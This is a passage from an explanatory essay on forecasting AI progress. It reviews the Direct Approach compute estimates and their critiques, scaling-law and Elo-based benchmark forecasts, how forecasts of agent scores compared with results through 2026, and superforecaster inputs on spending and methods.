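| Slowdown factor | Reducible loss needed | Compute, published Chinchilla formula (FLOP) | Compute, corrected formula (FLOP) |
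|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³³ |
| 53 | 0.017 | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 290 | 0.09 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |

The compute estimate varies by eight to ten orders of magnitude, depending on a number that Epoch AI got by polling its own staff. Reducible loss falls so slowly with compute that fooling the judge for ten times as long takes about 3 million times the compute under the published formula, or 400,000 times under the corrected one. GPT-4 used more compute than the lowest figure in the table and did not automate science.

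Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu also suggested trying the whole method on games such as chess and Go, where researchers know how much compute it took to reach human level.

### Compute and dates

In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett gives a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP for developing transformative AI with 2022 methods, and a hard upper limit of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

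Epoch AI made two adjustments to its own version of the estimate before turning it into dates. It lowered the probability of small compute requirements because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. It also moved every requirement two-sevenths of the way to 10²⁵ on a log scale, so that 10³² became 10³⁰. It made this second change because the method gives an upper bound. A model could transform science without learning to imitate scientists perfectly.

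The forecast then needs trends in spending on the largest training runs, in the compute a dollar buys, and in training methods. The first two give the compute available each year. Better methods multiply it, as in the effective-compute formula used with pretraining loss. For methods, Epoch AI started from the gain in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude (about 2.5 times) a year, and adjusted it with a guess at how much faster or slower the relevant models would improve. It also capped the total gain from methods and the share of the world economy that a single training run could consume.

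As a simplified example, suppose the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP and the largest run in 2023 used 10²⁵. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year and reaches the requirement in 2028. Epoch AI's full simulation gave a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084.

Other versions gave different medians. Convergence Analysis used an interactive version with a median of 2033. Raising the required length of text tenfold moved the median to 2057, and assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal one moved it to 2076. In a separate notebook version, replacing the published Chinchilla coefficients with the corrected ones moved the median from 2054 to 2044 and reduced the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP.

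### Can average loss tell us when a judge would notice?

The most serious problem, I think, would be a model that is nearly always convincing but occasionally makes an obvious mistake.

Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) compares this to the inexact hands in some AI-generated pictures. Suppose a model is perfect except that it gives nonsense a total probability of 0.1% at every token, which raises its loss by only 0.001. With a slowdown factor of 53, the formula predicts that a human judge would need about 93,000 tokens to detect it. But the model would write nonsense about once every 1,000 tokens, and any reader would notice immediately. The slowdown factor can't be constant if people miss subtle statistical differences but catch blatant errors at once. Here the forecast is too high, because the model is easier to detect than its loss implies.

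One reader of Barnett's post objected that a scaling law's floor is the best loss that one kind of model can reach with one kind of training, which need not equal the true unpredictability of text. Barnett replied that the two should be equal for a sufficiently flexible model, but accepted that limits such as how much text a model can read at once might make them differ. If the floor is only 0.03 above the true value, a judge with a slowdown factor of 53 never needs more than about 3,100 tokens, a little over half a paper, however much compute the developer uses. The standard error of the corrected floor is also 0.03, so the existing fit couldn't reveal such a gap.

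Readers also pointed out that the Chinchilla law describes web text rather than scientific papers, and that science involves experiments as well as writing. Barnett agreed with both points and thought the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting.

Other errors make the forecast too low. A program can play superb Go without playing like a person, and reinforcement learning rewards right answers whether or not they resemble human ones. Sempere therefore calls the result a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute, rather than a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

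### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

The other two methods build on the finding that a few weighted averages of benchmark scores capture most of the variation in those scores across models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted averages that best account for the differences between models. One average explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%.

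This gives each model m a short list of capability numbers, S_m, much like the single capability scale built from 38 benchmarks. Within a model family f, these numbers rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and a sigmoid, σ, converted them into a score on a harder task:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score}_m \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha)$$

The parameters θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more capability from the same compute, while β and α depend only on the task. A forecaster can therefore fit one sigmoid to models from many companies without knowing their losses or compute.

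Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei's group had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, the capability numbers predicted the rise in performance much better than training compute did. Using only models that scored well below GPT-4, they also predicted its results on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and the predictions for the emergent tasks held up.

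These tests support the second step of the forecast, from general capability to a particular score, but the forecaster still needs the first step. Predicting a new model's score on a hard test requires its scores on the easy ones, which don't exist until someone has trained it. Extending the trend for an older model family to more compute avoids that problem but again assumes that methods don't improve.

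### From a release date to an agent's score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) looked for a first step that would include the effect of better methods. They compared six ways to forecast the best score at a given time, three starting from training compute and three from release date. In each group, one predicted the benchmark score directly, one first predicted Ruan's first component, and one first predicted a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena.

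Elo ratings come from chess, where they rise with wins and fall with losses. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two models' answers and choose the better one, and each choice counts as a game. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings of models that were the best of their time, then a sigmoid from rating to score using all the models:

$$\text{Elo} = c \cdot \text{date} + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e \cdot \text{Elo} + f)$$

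They tested the six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by repeatedly fitting the curves to older models and predicting newer ones. The table gives the typical error, in points, for the leading models.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Ruan's first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

In both two-step methods, forecasts from release dates were more accurate than forecasts from compute, probably because leading models improve through better techniques as well as more compute. The first component gave the smallest error, but Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo rating for their main forecast because nearly every leading model has one. The tests are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be, since some covered only two months and few models were the best of their time.

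### What happened by early 2026

The main forecasts covered three benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench has machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human expert's performance.

An agent's score depends on both the model and the program that gives it tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple program and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best public agents. For January 2026, they predicted that the simple agent would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, and that the best public agents would score 87% and 66%. For RE-Bench, they had only one set of scores, from lightly tuned agents, so they made a single forecast of 0.73.

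Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best results for 2025 as 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 1.13 on RE-Bench. Among simple agents given only a command line, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8%, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). Two later results are relevant to the dates by which Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90%. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9% by April 2026, according to insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with a simple agent by September 1.

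| What they forecast | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agent, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% in February | 23 points too low |
| RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |
| Date of 90% on SWE-bench Verified, best agent | March 2026 | By April 2026 | About right |
| Date of 90% on SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | January 2028 | By September 2026 | At least 16 months too late |

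AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Cybench scores rose faster in 2025 than surveyed forecasters had expected on average. This suggests an error in the same direction as on RE-Bench, though the survey's forecasts were separate from Pimpale's.

The forecast for simple agents failed because it assumed they would stay far behind elaborate ones. The expected gap was 33 points, but the actual gap was about 4. Newer models evidently needed much less help from the surrounding program, perhaps because developers had trained them to reason and use tools. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts left out the new reasoning models and might be too conservative. Some of the gain may be less impressive than it looks, because the problems come from public code and newer models may have been trained on the solutions.

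Forecasts for the best SWE-bench agents were often too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* puts the best actual score at 74.5%. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, almost the same as Pimpale's. On RE-Bench, however, the survey's median of 1.1 was very close to the result and much more accurate than the extrapolated 0.73. The extrapolation may have been too low partly because the best agents in 2025 were probably tuned more than the agents used to fit the curve.

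These results don't show which step of the forecast was wrong. Ratings may have risen faster than the straight line, or newer models may be better agents than older models with the same rating. The second explanation is quite plausible, because Chatbot Arena users mostly judge answers in conversation, and training a model to fix software doesn't necessarily make its conversation more appealing.

### The best score at a given compute

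A developer with a fixed budget may care more about what good post-training could achieve than about the average model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing sets of scores and some 2,400 open models that they tested themselves. The models date from 2022 to March 2026, and many are different post-trained versions of the same base model.

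For each benchmark, they fitted a curve that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute, C, should score below:

$$q(C) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + b\log_{10} C)$$

Here y₀ is the lowest score, L is the height of the S-shaped rise, and b, which can't be negative, sets its steepness. The fitting penalty is 0.98 for every point by which a model beats the curve and 0.02 for every point by which it falls short. The curve therefore lies near the top of the scores, but a few unusually high scores can't pull it all the way up.

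Zhang and colleagues then divided the leaderboard models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. The table gives the limits at 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated from all four periods together.

| Benchmark | Limit at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the limit move? |
|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Little |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42% | Little |
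| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 56% | Little |
| MuSR, reasoning about long stories | 54% | Little |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 83% | Somewhat, early on |
| MATH Level 5, the hardest competition problems in MATH | 54% | Yes, upwards |

"Little" means that the share of new models below the old curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose standard, because the result would still count as stable if 4% of new models beat the curve, twice the intended share. The measure also ignores how far above the curve those models scored. A flat limit that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid, so this test alone is weak evidence that compute determines the limit.

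The newly tested models are stronger evidence because they include releases from a year after the leaderboard closed. The old limits still held for most tasks. The main exceptions were on MATH, where the limit rose mostly for models with a lot of pretraining compute. Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Post-training therefore seems to add little knowledge but much more skill at mathematics and following instructions. A forecast that ignores improvements in post-training will be much too low on some tests and nearly right on others.

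Zhang and colleagues also estimated limits by model size, and these changed much more than the limits at a given compute. Between the earliest and latest models, the limit for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Newer models of the same size often train on far more text, so the MMLU-Pro limit can rise at a given size while staying stable at a given compute. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.5 times as much compute as training it on 2 trillion.

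The method avoids errors in predicted loss, but it doesn't predict new kinds of post-training. When one arrives, too many models beat the old curve, and the forecaster has to fit a new one. Zhang and colleagues fit nearly the same curves at about a fifth of the testing cost by choosing the most informative models to test. Their tests between periods stayed within the range of compute already covered, so they show whether a limit lasts over time, not whether the curve extends to much larger models.

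### If spending or research changes pace

A forecast based on release dates automatically includes the effect of better methods, but it can't separate that effect from the effect of bigger budgets. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. On the hypothetical benchmark where ten times the compute adds 10 points, scores rise by about 11 points a year. If growth in compute then slows to 1.5 times a year, scores rise by only 6.5 points a year, and the release-date forecast overshoots by a further 4 points each year. A forecast that used the true compute but assumed fixed methods would be too low by about 5 points a year, so dropping that assumption has replaced one error with another of similar size in the opposite direction.

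In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar measured how much the Direct Approach depends on the same trends. Hadshar took inputs from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. Epoch AI's version at the time assumed that spending on the largest runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, and its median date was 2036. The superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11% and slower progress in methods, which moved the median to 2065. The experts' inputs gave a median of 2052. Spending made the largest difference, followed closely by methods.

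So far the superforecasters' figure for spending growth, 11% a year, looks much too low. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3 used about 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out less than two years earlier. At 11% a year, spending would have grown by only about a fifth over that time. The price of computing would have had to fall by a factor of about 18 to explain the rest of the increase, and it did not fall that far.

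With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median estimate was 3.75%. They were asked about a year of economic growth above 15%, which is a stricter test than a model that can write convincing papers. Better forecasts of spending, methods or loss wouldn't tell us how long it would take to get from such a model to that level of growth.
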